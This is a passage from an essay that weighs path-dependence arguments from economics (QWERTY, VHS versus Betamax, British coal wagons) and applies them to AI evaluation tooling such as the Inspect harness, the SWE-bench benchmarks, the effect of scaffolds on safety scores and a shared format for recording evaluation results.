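The result did not hold when the payoffs were changed slightly. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with the original software and 108 students at a Norwegian business school. For some groups, they raised only the payoff a participant earned on the worse platform when both people of the opposite type were there and no one else of their own type was. In one version it went from 13 to 24 before fees. This is like being a seller with two customers and no rival, which cannot last because the other seller would want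 to move there too. The change did not alter anyone's best response to the others, so in standard theory it should not have mattered.

In the last contests of each session, participants chose the better platform between 93 and 99 percent of the time under the original payoffs, but between 24 and 51 percent of the time under the altered ones. They seemed to repeat whatever had recently paid them well, and an occasional large reward on the worse platform kept drawing them back. Contrary to Hossain and Morgan's finding, a head start for the worse platform also lowered a participant's chance of choosing the better one, by about 11 percentage points with the altered payoffs and about 9 with the original ones. Heggedal and Helland are less sure of the second figure.

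With the altered payoffs, participants did not settle on any platform. From one period to the next, 27 percent of them changed platform, against 4 percent with the original payoffs. These failures are therefore not lock-in on a bad platform, and Heggedal and Helland say themselves that they are not "QWERTY" outcomes. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) also found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when one was plainly better. But Heggedal and Helland point to an exception in that study, where the better platform got only 50 to 60 percent when the worse one was the safer choice for someone unsure what the others would do.

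The experiments support Liebowitz and Margolis for cases where people know the payoffs and can switch for free. Every participant had the full payoff table and could change platform each period without charge, but typists in the 1890s had neither advantage. Bozzo (2009) also objected that the payoffs left out learning by use and complementary products, which account for much of the lock-in in Arthur's examples. No participant faced a technology that was poor at first but would have improved with use.

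### The keyboard evidence

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis attacked the best-known example of lock-in to a worse technology, the QWERTY keyboard. David had repeated a claim that retraining a typist on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of the start of training. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that this claim and others like it rested on dubious experiments, and that the experiments they trusted more implied retraining could never be profitable. They cited three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was on average 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent faster, as Kay (2011) notes in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that Dvorak had no clear advantage. Puffert reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts Dvorak's speed advantage at about 10 percent.

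An advantage of this size is small compared with the time needed to relearn typing. Someone who types for four hours a day and becomes 5 percent faster saves about eleven minutes a day. If relearning took 100 hours (an illustrative figure), the typist would need more than two working years to get the time back. So staying with QWERTY is probably sensible for people who already know it, and it is not a remediable error.

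Kay draws a different conclusion from the same figures. He argues that in a competitive market even a 2 percent advantage would normally let the better product win unless something blocked it, and that the obvious obstacles are the ones David described. His argument is strongest for people who have not yet learned to type. They have nothing to unlearn, but they learn QWERTY anyway because the machines and the teaching are set up for it. The figures therefore fit David's account of why the keyboard persists, but they give little reason to change it.

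The critique is weaker on how QWERTY won. David argued that independent typing schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY first. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that typewriter makers could have offered training with their machines, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that the makers did so in the years that mattered. They did undermine the popular story that a single typing contest decided the matter, by showing that users of other keyboards also won well-known contests. Even so, QWERTY remained the standard example of lock-in. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) reports that a *Harvard Law Review* article from January of that year used it to argue that luck alone decides who wins.

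Kay then looked at the design itself. On the first typewriters, two typebars were most likely to jam if they hung next to each other in the ring under the paper, and the position of the keys mattered only because it determined the position of the bars. In a test published in 2013, which Galbraith and Kay describe, he counted how often neighbouring typebars would have had to strike one after the other to type Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak, so Dvorak would have been the worse layout on the machine that Sholes built.

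Kay had also tested the story that Sholes put the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row for salesmen. If letters had been assigned to the three rows at random, the chance of all seven different letters being in the top row would be about one in 5,500. This makes an accident unlikely, but it does not prove the sales story, because Sholes started from an alphabetical keyboard and moved keys for other reasons.

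The finding about jams gives each side some support. It suggests that QWERTY was a good choice in 1873, so nobody made an avoidable error then. It also fits the kind of lock-in that Arthur thought most common, in which a sensible early choice outlives the conditions it suited. In 2011 Kay said that his results strongly supported David and Arthur. Margolis responded to the 2013 paper with a friendly comment, "A tip of the hat to Kay and QWERTY". He proposed trying the method on French and German texts and the European versions of the keyboard. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* opens with that proposal. Also in 2013, Arthur described the keyboard dispute as part of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy.

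Galbraith and Kay now want to take QWERTY out of the path dependence debate. In their view it was part of a clever business strategy, and its inventors kept the principle behind it secret. Their evidence for the secrecy is thin. Among some six hundred documents from the inventors' circle they found only a few minor references to the keyboard's design, and they read this scarcity as evidence of a trade secret. It could equally mean that the inventors did not think the layout very important. James Densmore, Sholes's partner, wrote in November 1872 that a recent change to the keyboard made "little or no difference", but that it was "better to have them all alike". If that was his view, he saw the value of a standard layout before there was a market.

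### What decided VHS against Betamax

The contest between VHS and Betamax video recorders is a better test than the keyboard, because both systems had owners who promoted them. Arthur had suggested in 1990 that if Betamax was technically superior, as many people believed, the market had not chosen the best outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis found little evidence that it was superior. The machines were very similar, and in four reviews the magazine *Consumer Reports* found the VHS picture better twice, the Betamax picture better once, and no difference once.

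The real difference between Betamax and VHS was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one no bigger than a paperback book, and its tapes held one hour when it began selling Betamax in April 1975. JVC made the VHS cassette larger, which allowed two hours, enough for a film. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years and extended its tape to two hours. But JVC's parent, Matsushita, wanted RCA as its American partner, and RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita had a four-hour machine working within six weeks, and RCA put its version on sale in the summer of 1977. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines in the United States, cut its price to $996, just below RCA's $1,000, but within months VHS was outselling Betamax there. By mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, and by 1984 every maker except Sony had switched to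 VHS.

This history is strong evidence against a simple story of early luck, because the system with the head start lost. The owners also recruited partners and competed on price for buyers who cared about the future size of the network, as Liebowitz and Margolis say owners do. They add that VHS won in the United States, Europe and Japan, which would be unlikely by chance alone. However, these were not three independent trials, because many of the same manufacturers sold in all three markets.

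Whether VHS's win over Betamax was path dependent is a separate question. Puffert reports that Cusumano and colleagues traced the early lead of VHS to three decisions: JVC shared its system with several large competitors while Sony went ahead without major partners, the VHS group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, and JVC chose the longer tape. Sony's tapes soon became long enough for a football game, so on Puffert's reading a temporary weakness may have had permanent effects. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the VHS advantage was permanent, because at any given playing time a larger cassette can run its tape faster and so record a better picture. He seems right about picture quality, but that doesn't show that buyers in 1985 would have cared enough about the difference to overturn a large Betamax lead.

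### British coal wagons

The closest thing to a third-degree case in this literature is the British coal wagon. Well into the twentieth century, British trains carried coal in small, badly braked wagons, which the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915 as "silly little bobtailed carriages". The historian Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that larger modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and earned a social return of about 24 percent. The railways did not switch until the government nationalised them and the coal mines after the Second World War.

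The wagons belonged to mines and other private owners, and nineteenth-century regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay high compensation. A railway would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons were gone. Each railway therefore expected a poor return from a change that would have paid well for the country as a whole. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they let customers take small deliveries of coal, but Scott found that few customers benefited.

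The case is still open on the strict test, because Scott didn't ask what it would have cost to change the property rules, and without that figure nobody can say whether the gain was larger than the full cost. But the case shows a weakness in counting every obstacle as a cost. The obstacles here came largely from rules that Parliament could change, and the wagons disappeared soon after it changed them. Liebowitz and Margolis were right that a bad standard survives only where change is expensive, but the expense can depend on a law.

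### David's reply

David thought the critics focused on the wrong subject. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he defines a path-dependent process as a non-ergodic one, which cannot "shake free" of its history (David 2000). This definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and he adds that an obsession with inefficiency did not lead him to the idea. According to Puffert, David regards the category of third-degree path dependence as incoherent.

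He also objected that Liebowitz and Margolis had described path dependence with a phrase from chaos theory, "sensitive dependence on initial conditions". A chaotic system follows fixed rules, so two copies that start exactly alike will end in the same place. Path-dependent processes involve chance, so two of Page's Polya urns can start with identical balls and end with very different mixtures because the draws differed. David also denies that such a process must be unpredictable or inefficient. He has a point about the definition, but Liebowitz and Margolis did not invent those two properties, which Arthur had listed when he described increasing returns.

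David's own wording also invited criticism. He wrote in 1985 that the industry standardised prematurely on "the wrong system" and that decentralised decisions have kept it there. Liebowitz and Margolis read this as a claim of avoidable error, which a central decision-maker could have corrected. Puffert thinks they made too much of part of one sentence, and that David may only have meant that it's expensive to get everyone to switch at once. Either way, David's argument about typewriters and typing schools does not depend on that sentence.

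Part of the disagreement is about what "lock-in" means. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on path dependence defines it as being stuck with something bad, or at least shut out of something better. David and Arthur use the word for any outcome that has become stable, so their examples can be locked in without being mistakes. The two sides also need different evidence. Early work can change where things end up if the process is non-ergodic. To justify paying for a change of standard today, one has to show that the present outcome is remediable.

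### Testing a claim that a safety tool is locked in

Someone who says that a safety tool is locked in, and that this is a problem, should be able to name a better alternative that exists and that people have tried on the same work. It isn't enough to claim that a tool might have become better if others had developed it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of claim "hypothetical path dependence". Their example is that electric cars might be better than petrol cars today if everyone had worked on batteries for a century. They say that no evidence can confirm or refute such a claim.

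The next question is whether the benefits of switching would exceed the costs. Suppose that all sixty laboratories in the example from Arthur's model have settled on harness A, although B is worth one unit more per laboratory on average. If rewriting its tests costs each laboratory two units, moving everyone to B would leave the group 60 units worse off. The choice of A is therefore not a remediable error, even though B is the better harness. Similarly, many railway engineers think that Stephenson's gauge is narrower than it should be, but that widening it would cost more than it saved.

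Even if a switch would be worthwhile, somebody has to organise it. An owner of the better tool could do so and profit, as Matsushita did with VHS. Users of a free tool have to find another way to organise a switch, and each may gain nothing by switching alone. Puffert describes farmers who could control pests with insects instead of chemicals only if their neighbours did the same, because pesticide drifts between fields. Where many farms were involved, persuading all of them often cost too much.

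Liebowitz and Margolis are optimistic because people who know they would gain from a better path will be willing to pay for it. This reasoning is harder to apply to safety than to video recorders. The buyer of a video recorder got the benefit of a longer tape, but much of the benefit of a better safety test would go to members of the public, who do not choose the test, may never hear of it and have no simple way of paying a laboratory to use it. Their gains count in full when judging whether a change is worth making, but provide no money to anyone who could make it.

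## Are AI evaluation harnesses locked in?

The most likely candidate for lock-in among AI safety tools is Inspect, an evaluation harness that the UK government's AI Safety Institute released as open-source software in May 2024. The institute, which tests advanced AI models, was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. At least two well-known testing organisations have since replaced their own harnesses with Inspect. Arthur's model predicts this kind of convergence once a technology is far enough ahead, but the organisations may also have switched because Inspect was better.

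### What Inspect does

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts, which are a dataset, one or more solvers, and a scorer. The harness's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, explains them with a small test of whether a model can keep track of what different people know. The dataset is a table that pairs each question with its correct answer. In one question, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. Solvers are the steps that produce the model's answer. Here, one tells the model to reason step by step, the next collects its answer, and the last has the model criticise that answer. The scorer then marks the result by comparing text or, as here, by having a model grade it. A task packages these parts together, and a user can run the same task on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other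 suppliers by changing one line of a command.

Tests of AI agents need additional features. Inspect can confine code that a model writes to a sandbox, a separate computing environment meant to keep the code away from other systems. Researchers can set rules for which of the agent's actions need approval, or have a person attempt the same task for comparison. Inspect also logs every run, so researchers can read the individual answers behind a surprising score.

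Users can replace any of these parts. A research group can write its own solver or scorer, or connect an agent it built with another framework. So a group that adopts Inspect still decides how to ask its questions and score the answers.

### How far Inspect has spread

J.J. Allaire, who led Inspect's development, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by late 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published on 18 June 2026, reported more than 240 contributors, and more than 200 ready-made evaluations in Inspect Evals, a companion collection. The second figure probably refers to tasks, because the maintainers counted a little over 120 evaluations and 200 tasks that spring, and one evaluation can contain several tasks. Neither the contributor count nor the evaluation count shows what share of new users choose Inspect over its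 rivals, which a claim of lock-in would need.

The institute wanted other people to use Inspect, which was meant to foster collaboration on safety testing, particularly in the public sector (Allaire 2024, *Case Study*, "Open Source and Market Shaping"). Liebowitz and Margolis proposed that a technology's owner could recover early subsidies from later users. Inspect has no such owner, but it had a government that needed the tool for its own work and was willing to give it away.

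### Why Apollo Research and METR switched

Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. It had spent about a year developing its own harness and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to retire that harness and build all its new tests in Inspect. In Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the staff set out their reasons in unusual detail. Most of them correspond to something in Arthur's or David's account:

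| Apollo's consideration | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Groups can build difficult parts, such as secure sandboxes, once instead of separately | Set-up costs |
| Partners can run each other's tests without rewriting them | Network effect |
| Staff in different groups can compare code and discuss tests in the same terms | Network effect, through shared skills |
| Inspect has tools that Apollo's harness lacked, such as web browsing | Complementary products |
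| Inspect will probably gain features that Apollo would need months to build | Expectations |
| Inspect is a natural meeting point for the community | Coordination and expectations |
| Rewriting existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs | Switching cost |
| Apollo would have less control, a less specialised tool and a longer wait for new features | Natural preference for its own harness |
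| Good open-source tools help everyone | None (a wish to support a public good) |
| Inspect's developers answer questions quickly | None (a quality of the team) |

Apollo's own harness suited it better than Inspect in some ways. For example, it had type safety (automatic checks that catch certain programming errors), which Inspect lacked. Apollo's decision to switch to Inspect fits Arthur's model, in which enough other users can outweigh a natural preference, but those users were only part of the attraction. Apollo would have gained Inspect's web browsing tools even if AISI had been the only other user. The clearest network benefit was easier sharing of tests, because Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests to its partners' frameworks. Apollo encouraged other groups to adopt Inspect and expected the benefits to grow as more of them did.

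Apollo's expectations of Inspect also mattered. In its 2026 account, UK AISI wrote that Apollo had cited secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), which would take Apollo months to build. Apollo's announcement describes these as features it expected Inspect to add. It was relying on continued development, and it thought the developers would maintain the software "for at least a few years". Its confidence was partly in particular people, since it praised Allaire's team for answering hard questions within minutes or hours. By June 2026, AISI was describing Allaire as the founder of Meridian Labs, though this does not mean he had stopped working on Inspect.

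METR, a research organisation best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, built its harness, Vivaria, in 2023, the year before Inspect came out. On the *Vivaria* website, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects. Vivaria still works, but METR is winding down development of new features.

METR (2026) reported in January that it had moved its measurements to Inspect and revised its tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. If a model's result changes after both revisions, one has to run the same tasks on both harnesses to know how much of the change came from the harness. METR has since built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect, so leaving Inspect would now mean rebuilding that platform as well.

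Apollo and METR kept testing models while they replaced their harnesses, so the practice did not depend on the old infrastructure. Vivaria was replaced despite its head start. But these switches do not show that Inspect's users could leave as easily as they joined, because both organisations moved from a private harness to one that many others shared, and increasing returns favour moves in that direction. Apollo estimated that its move would take weeks, when its own harness was only about a year old. Moving out of Inspect will take longer with every test that a group writes for it.

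Rival harnesses are still in use. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, ran a set of programming problems on a harness called Harbor. CAIS fixed several faults in Harbor and shared a version of the problems for other Harbor users, so that harness also improves with use. To check its set-up, CAIS reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for its model GPT-5.4. A group can therefore use a different harness and still produce comparable results, if it does this extra work. The harnesses may continue to coexist, as Arthur's model allows, or one may still displace the others.

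### How OpenAI dropped two standard tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and people can replace it without changing the harness that runs it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in twelve open-source Python projects. A model sees the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if hidden tests show that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

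Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then began to report scores on it whenever they released a leading model. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model has become dangerous.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One hidden test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. If nobody can pass those 82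 problems fairly, a model can hardly score above 84 percent without an unfair advantage, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the answers. It asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recall the problems, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This is an example of drift, because the 500 problems stayed the same but became a weaker test as more of the material got into the models' training data.

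OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of those problems broken, while a separate check by AI agents and a human reviewer found 200 broken. It estimates that about 30 percent are faulty.

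This is good evidence that a large company can abandon a standard test quickly. Unlike a typist trying to leave QWERTY, OpenAI did not need anyone else to change. But others still use the test. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, but still runs it, and upgraded its own set-up for it in February 2026. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 100 of the benchmark's problems for an experiment on models they had chosen from a leaderboard in April 2026, two months after OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

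The method behind the test also outlasted it. SWE-bench Pro took its problems from the history of software projects too, and many had the same fault of overly strict tests. OpenAI explained that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so they are poorly suited to judging other correct solutions. The method persists at least partly because project histories already contain problems and tests, whereas having experts write them privately, which OpenAI now favours, takes a lot of resources, according to OpenAI.

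When OpenAI withdrew its second recommendation, SWE-bench Pro, it asked others to develop new benchmarks with experienced programmers but did not name a replacement. No outside body required SWE-bench Pro, so OpenAI could easily drop a bad test, but it also had no obligation to replace it.

### Who keeps the shared tests working

Unlike a keyboard layout, a collection of software tests stops working without upkeep, because it depends on other software that keeps changing. For example, a new version of a widely used package from the AI company Hugging Face stopped some evaluations in Inspect Evals from working. Such a change can also alter a test's results without anyone noticing.

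A team at Arcadia Impact, which has worked under contract to AISI since January 2025, maintains the collection. Jay Bailey, head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, explains that the team is separate from the one that develops Inspect. In a 2025 appeal for additional money, Arcadia said it expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025, an annual rate of just over £200,000. It had asked for an increase from 1.5 to 3 full-time staff, but budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax reduced the number to 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most requests on schedule and would have fewer than 45.

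Users of this small operation included AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Arcadia asked for $50,000 and received it from individual grant-makers on the funding site Manifund. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his grant-making budget and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

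Users also told Arcadia that they did not always trust the tests. Some crashed and others failed silently, for example because a tool had the wrong settings or a model got a high score without really doing the task. Users therefore ran their own quality checks, repeating work that the shared collection should have saved them. Growth made this harder because each new contributor brought more code to review. More users can therefore also make a shared tool worse for each of them, as in Arthur's case of diminishing returns, unless its funding grows too.

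Inspect Evals stopped accepting new test code on 8 May 2026. *About the Register* explains that the maintainers could not keep up the quality and compatibility of so many tests in one package. People who write new tests now keep the code themselves, and Inspect Evals lists where to find it. The old tests remain available. Tests are now less likely to break one another, but a new test no longer has to go through the maintainers' lengthy quality review before it is listed. The maintainers plan to tell users more about the quality of each test so that users can decide which to trust.

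Because the tests are public, AI companies can also train their models on them. Bailey advises anyone publishing a test to consider whether they would mind this. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can lose value as it becomes better known. A harness doesn't have this problem, since a model gains little from knowing which software is running the test. Increasing returns are therefore more likely to entrench a harness than any particular set of questions.

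A shared harness is less secure in its position than a railway gauge. Inspect and its tests can keep their lead only while someone pays to maintain them. If AISI stopped doing so, anyone could still copy the code for free, and other users could take over, as some grant-makers already did for a few months.

### What a single way of testing could cost

If evaluators settled on one harness and all used it in the same way, their scores would be easier to compare but would share any distortion in the method. Two recent studies of scaffolds suggest that such distortions can be large. A scaffold is the software that controls what a model sees at each step, which tools it can use, and how its answers are combined.

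*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) analysed 60,112 scored answers from six AI models to questions from four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, another had a critic review its answer, and a third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts and combined the results. Gringras preregistered his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, and listed his later departures from the plan.

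When asked directly, models gave safe answers 75.9 percent of the time. The loop and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Map-reduce did worse partly because most of the questions were multiple choice, and it usually left out the answer options when it split them up. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and retested five models. Four recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss, and the fifth, Meta's Llama 4, recovered none.

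In a smaller experiment, he asked five models the same 220 questions both with and without answer options:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The differences come from the whole procedure, not only the wording of the question, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while an AI model judged the open-ended ones. The samples were also small, with 70 questions on sycophancy and 30 on truthfulness. Even so, the procedure changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1 to 42.1 percent with answer options, but Opus won by 75 to 60 percent without them. If every evaluator used multiple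 choice, they would all conclude that GPT-5.2 was less sycophantic and would have no conflicting result to make them doubt it.

Averages can hide differences between models too. Map-reduce changed the overall sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A harness with one built-in scaffold would favour some models over others.

Gringras built his testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and he acknowledges this conflict of interest. Excluding Opus's results reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding does not depend on them. He also asks for an independent group to repeat the work with software built with another model's help. In a further test, a fault in his code for reading answers produced a false gap of 48 points, which he discovered by looking at the answers.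 If everyone had used a harness with that fault, different groups would have reported the same wrong figure. A harness with more users also gives more people the chance to find a fault, but the complaints about silent failures in Inspect Evals suggest that this can take a while.

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold, which they call the "execution harness", often matters more than the model. They collected published results that compared different scaffolds on the same model. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the problems with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart on the standard scaffold. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one scaffold and 34 percent with another.

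Many engineering differences affect these published comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice each with a minimal, an improved and a full scaffold. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised the models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while models using the same scaffold differed by 2.5 to 5 points. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

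The ratio of 7.8 comes largely from the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar leaderboard scores and three scaffolds that differed on purpose, so the scaffolds were bound to look more important than the models. They do not claim that the ratio holds generally. They also found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Two of those reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold, a difference of one attempt out of 200. But the rise of at least 8.5 points with the full scaffold is harder to attribute to luck.

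Both studies suggest that relying on a single procedure is risky. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but warn that the ranking holds only for that scaffold and that fixing it gives up improvements elsewhere. They prefer requiring everyone to disclose the scaffold they used. Gringras wants evaluators to test each configuration in which people will use a model.

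Evaluators could converge on Inspect without converging on one way of asking questions, because users can replace its solvers and scorers. They could still end up with one way if most people run the ready-made tests with their default settings. A shared harness would also make Gringras's proposal easier to carry out, since a researcher could change the solver and keep everything else the same.

### Which degree of path dependence the evidence supports

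The evidence supports at most first-degree path dependence, the harmless kind, for Inspect itself. Apollo gave up type safety and some control, but it had tried both harnesses and judged the trade-off worthwhile. METR made the same choice, and neither organization has named an existing harness better suited to its needs that it cannot adopt.

Even first-degree path dependence is not certain. Vivaria came first but lost to Inspect, whose development a government paid for. If that support explains the result, Inspect might have won under almost any order of events, like the brown balls that took over Page's urn in every run. The outcome would still have depended on which tool the government chose to support, but little on the chance order in which groups adopted it.

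SWE-bench Verified is closer to the second degree, in which people regret a choice for reasons they could not have foreseen. Three engineers had checked each problem in 2024, and the remaining faults were found only after further large reviews. Contamination was easier to predict, because the problems and their solutions were public from the start. But calling the choice an avoidable error would require showing that a privately written benchmark was feasible in 2024 and worth its higher cost, and OpenAI's account gives no estimate of either.

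The best candidate for a third-degree error is the habit of reporting safety scores from a single question format or scaffold. Evaluators know that scores depend on the procedure, and they can try several, as Gringras did for six models. But he didn't estimate whether better release decisions would justify the cost of the extra tests. Even if the habit is an error, Inspect does not require it.

Inspect could still become harder to leave. The register its maintainers opened in May 2026 accepts only tests that depend on Inspect, so each new entry is one more test that users of another harness would have to convert. Much of that work would be unnecessary if the other harness could run those tests unchanged or read Inspect's logs.

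## Can evaluators share a format without freezing a bad one?

A common format for test results would let a laboratory change its harness and still compare new scores with old ones. But its designers must decide early what a result includes, and anything they leave out may stay missing for a long time. A discrepancy from 2023 shows what a bare score can omit.

### One model, one test, two scores

That year Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, ran a public leaderboard of open models. Readers noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA, scored far lower on a test called MMLU than Meta had reported. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, each with four options. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the software used to run the test. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.7 percent with Stanford University's HELM and 48.8 percent with lm-eval-harness,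 which the non-profit research group EleutherAI develops.

The programs used the same questions but had different rules for what counted as an answer. MMLU's original code compared the probabilities of only the letters A to D and took the most likely one. HELM considered the model's whole vocabulary, so a model got no point if it gave "Zygote" a higher probability as the next word than any of the letters. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and text.

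| Model | HELM | EleutherAI's harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 27.8% | 35.0% | 25.4% |

EleutherAI's method lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones, so no fixed correction would convert one method's scores into another's. EleutherAI's method also changed the ranking. Falcon 40B was 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA 65B on EleutherAI's harness and 6.6 points behind on HELM.

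Naming the harness doesn't fully solve the problem, since harnesses change. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, so their harness's scores mean different things before and after the update. HELM's developers changed their method too. In Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), they had models write out the answer letter and used the same prompts for every model except Anthropic's Claude.

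### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is a format for such results, together with a public collection of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe it as a translation layer that sits above the harnesses and runs no tests itself. Each record is a JSON file, a kind of structured text that programs can read, and covers one run of tests on one model. It has five blocks:

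| Block | What it holds | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score, and whether the evaluator also made the model | A developer may have reason to flatter its own model |
| Model | The model's name and the service or software that ran it | The same model can answer differently on different services |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are | These settings can change the score |
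| Results | Each score, with its scale and direction | 0.31 is a good score for toxicity but a poor one for coding |
| Individual answers (optional) | The prompts, outputs and scores for each question | They can show why two totals differ |

Under this scheme, both LLaMA scores are valid records. Each record includes the harness used, so readers can see why the scores might differ, and the maintainers do not decide which is right.

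The format has nine top-level fields, seven of them required: the format's version, an identifier for the run, the record's creation time, the source, the harness, the model and the results. The other two, the date of the test and the individual answers, are optional. The configuration settings within each result are also optional.

The harness field is compulsory, but a record can satisfy the format without identifying the harness, the one fact that explained the LLaMA discrepancy. According to Batzner and colleagues, if someone submitted another LLaMA score without naming the harness, the checking software would issue a warning but accept the record. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* reports that in July 2026 the project's contributors discussed showing "unknown" as an example of how to fill in the harness's name and version.

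The designers deliberately accepted partial records, because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, add that earlier schemes asking evaluators to fill in new forms never caught on widely. Their own project combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and displays warnings about missing information. When they applied it to about 102,000 results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Discrepancies like LLaMA's therefore seem to be common where there are scores to compare.

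By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Its contributors had found 31 different reporting formats. These figures measure how much they gathered and are only weak evidence of how many evaluators write in the new format themselves. About 71 percent of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. In 98 percent of all results, the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown.

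### How the format can change

The designers collected detailed comments from about 40 researchers and looser ones from about 110. They included a field only if some existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for understanding or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. The first condition favours what evaluators were already recording, which is a drawback if nobody records the important facts. Other information can go into free-form slots labelled "additional details".

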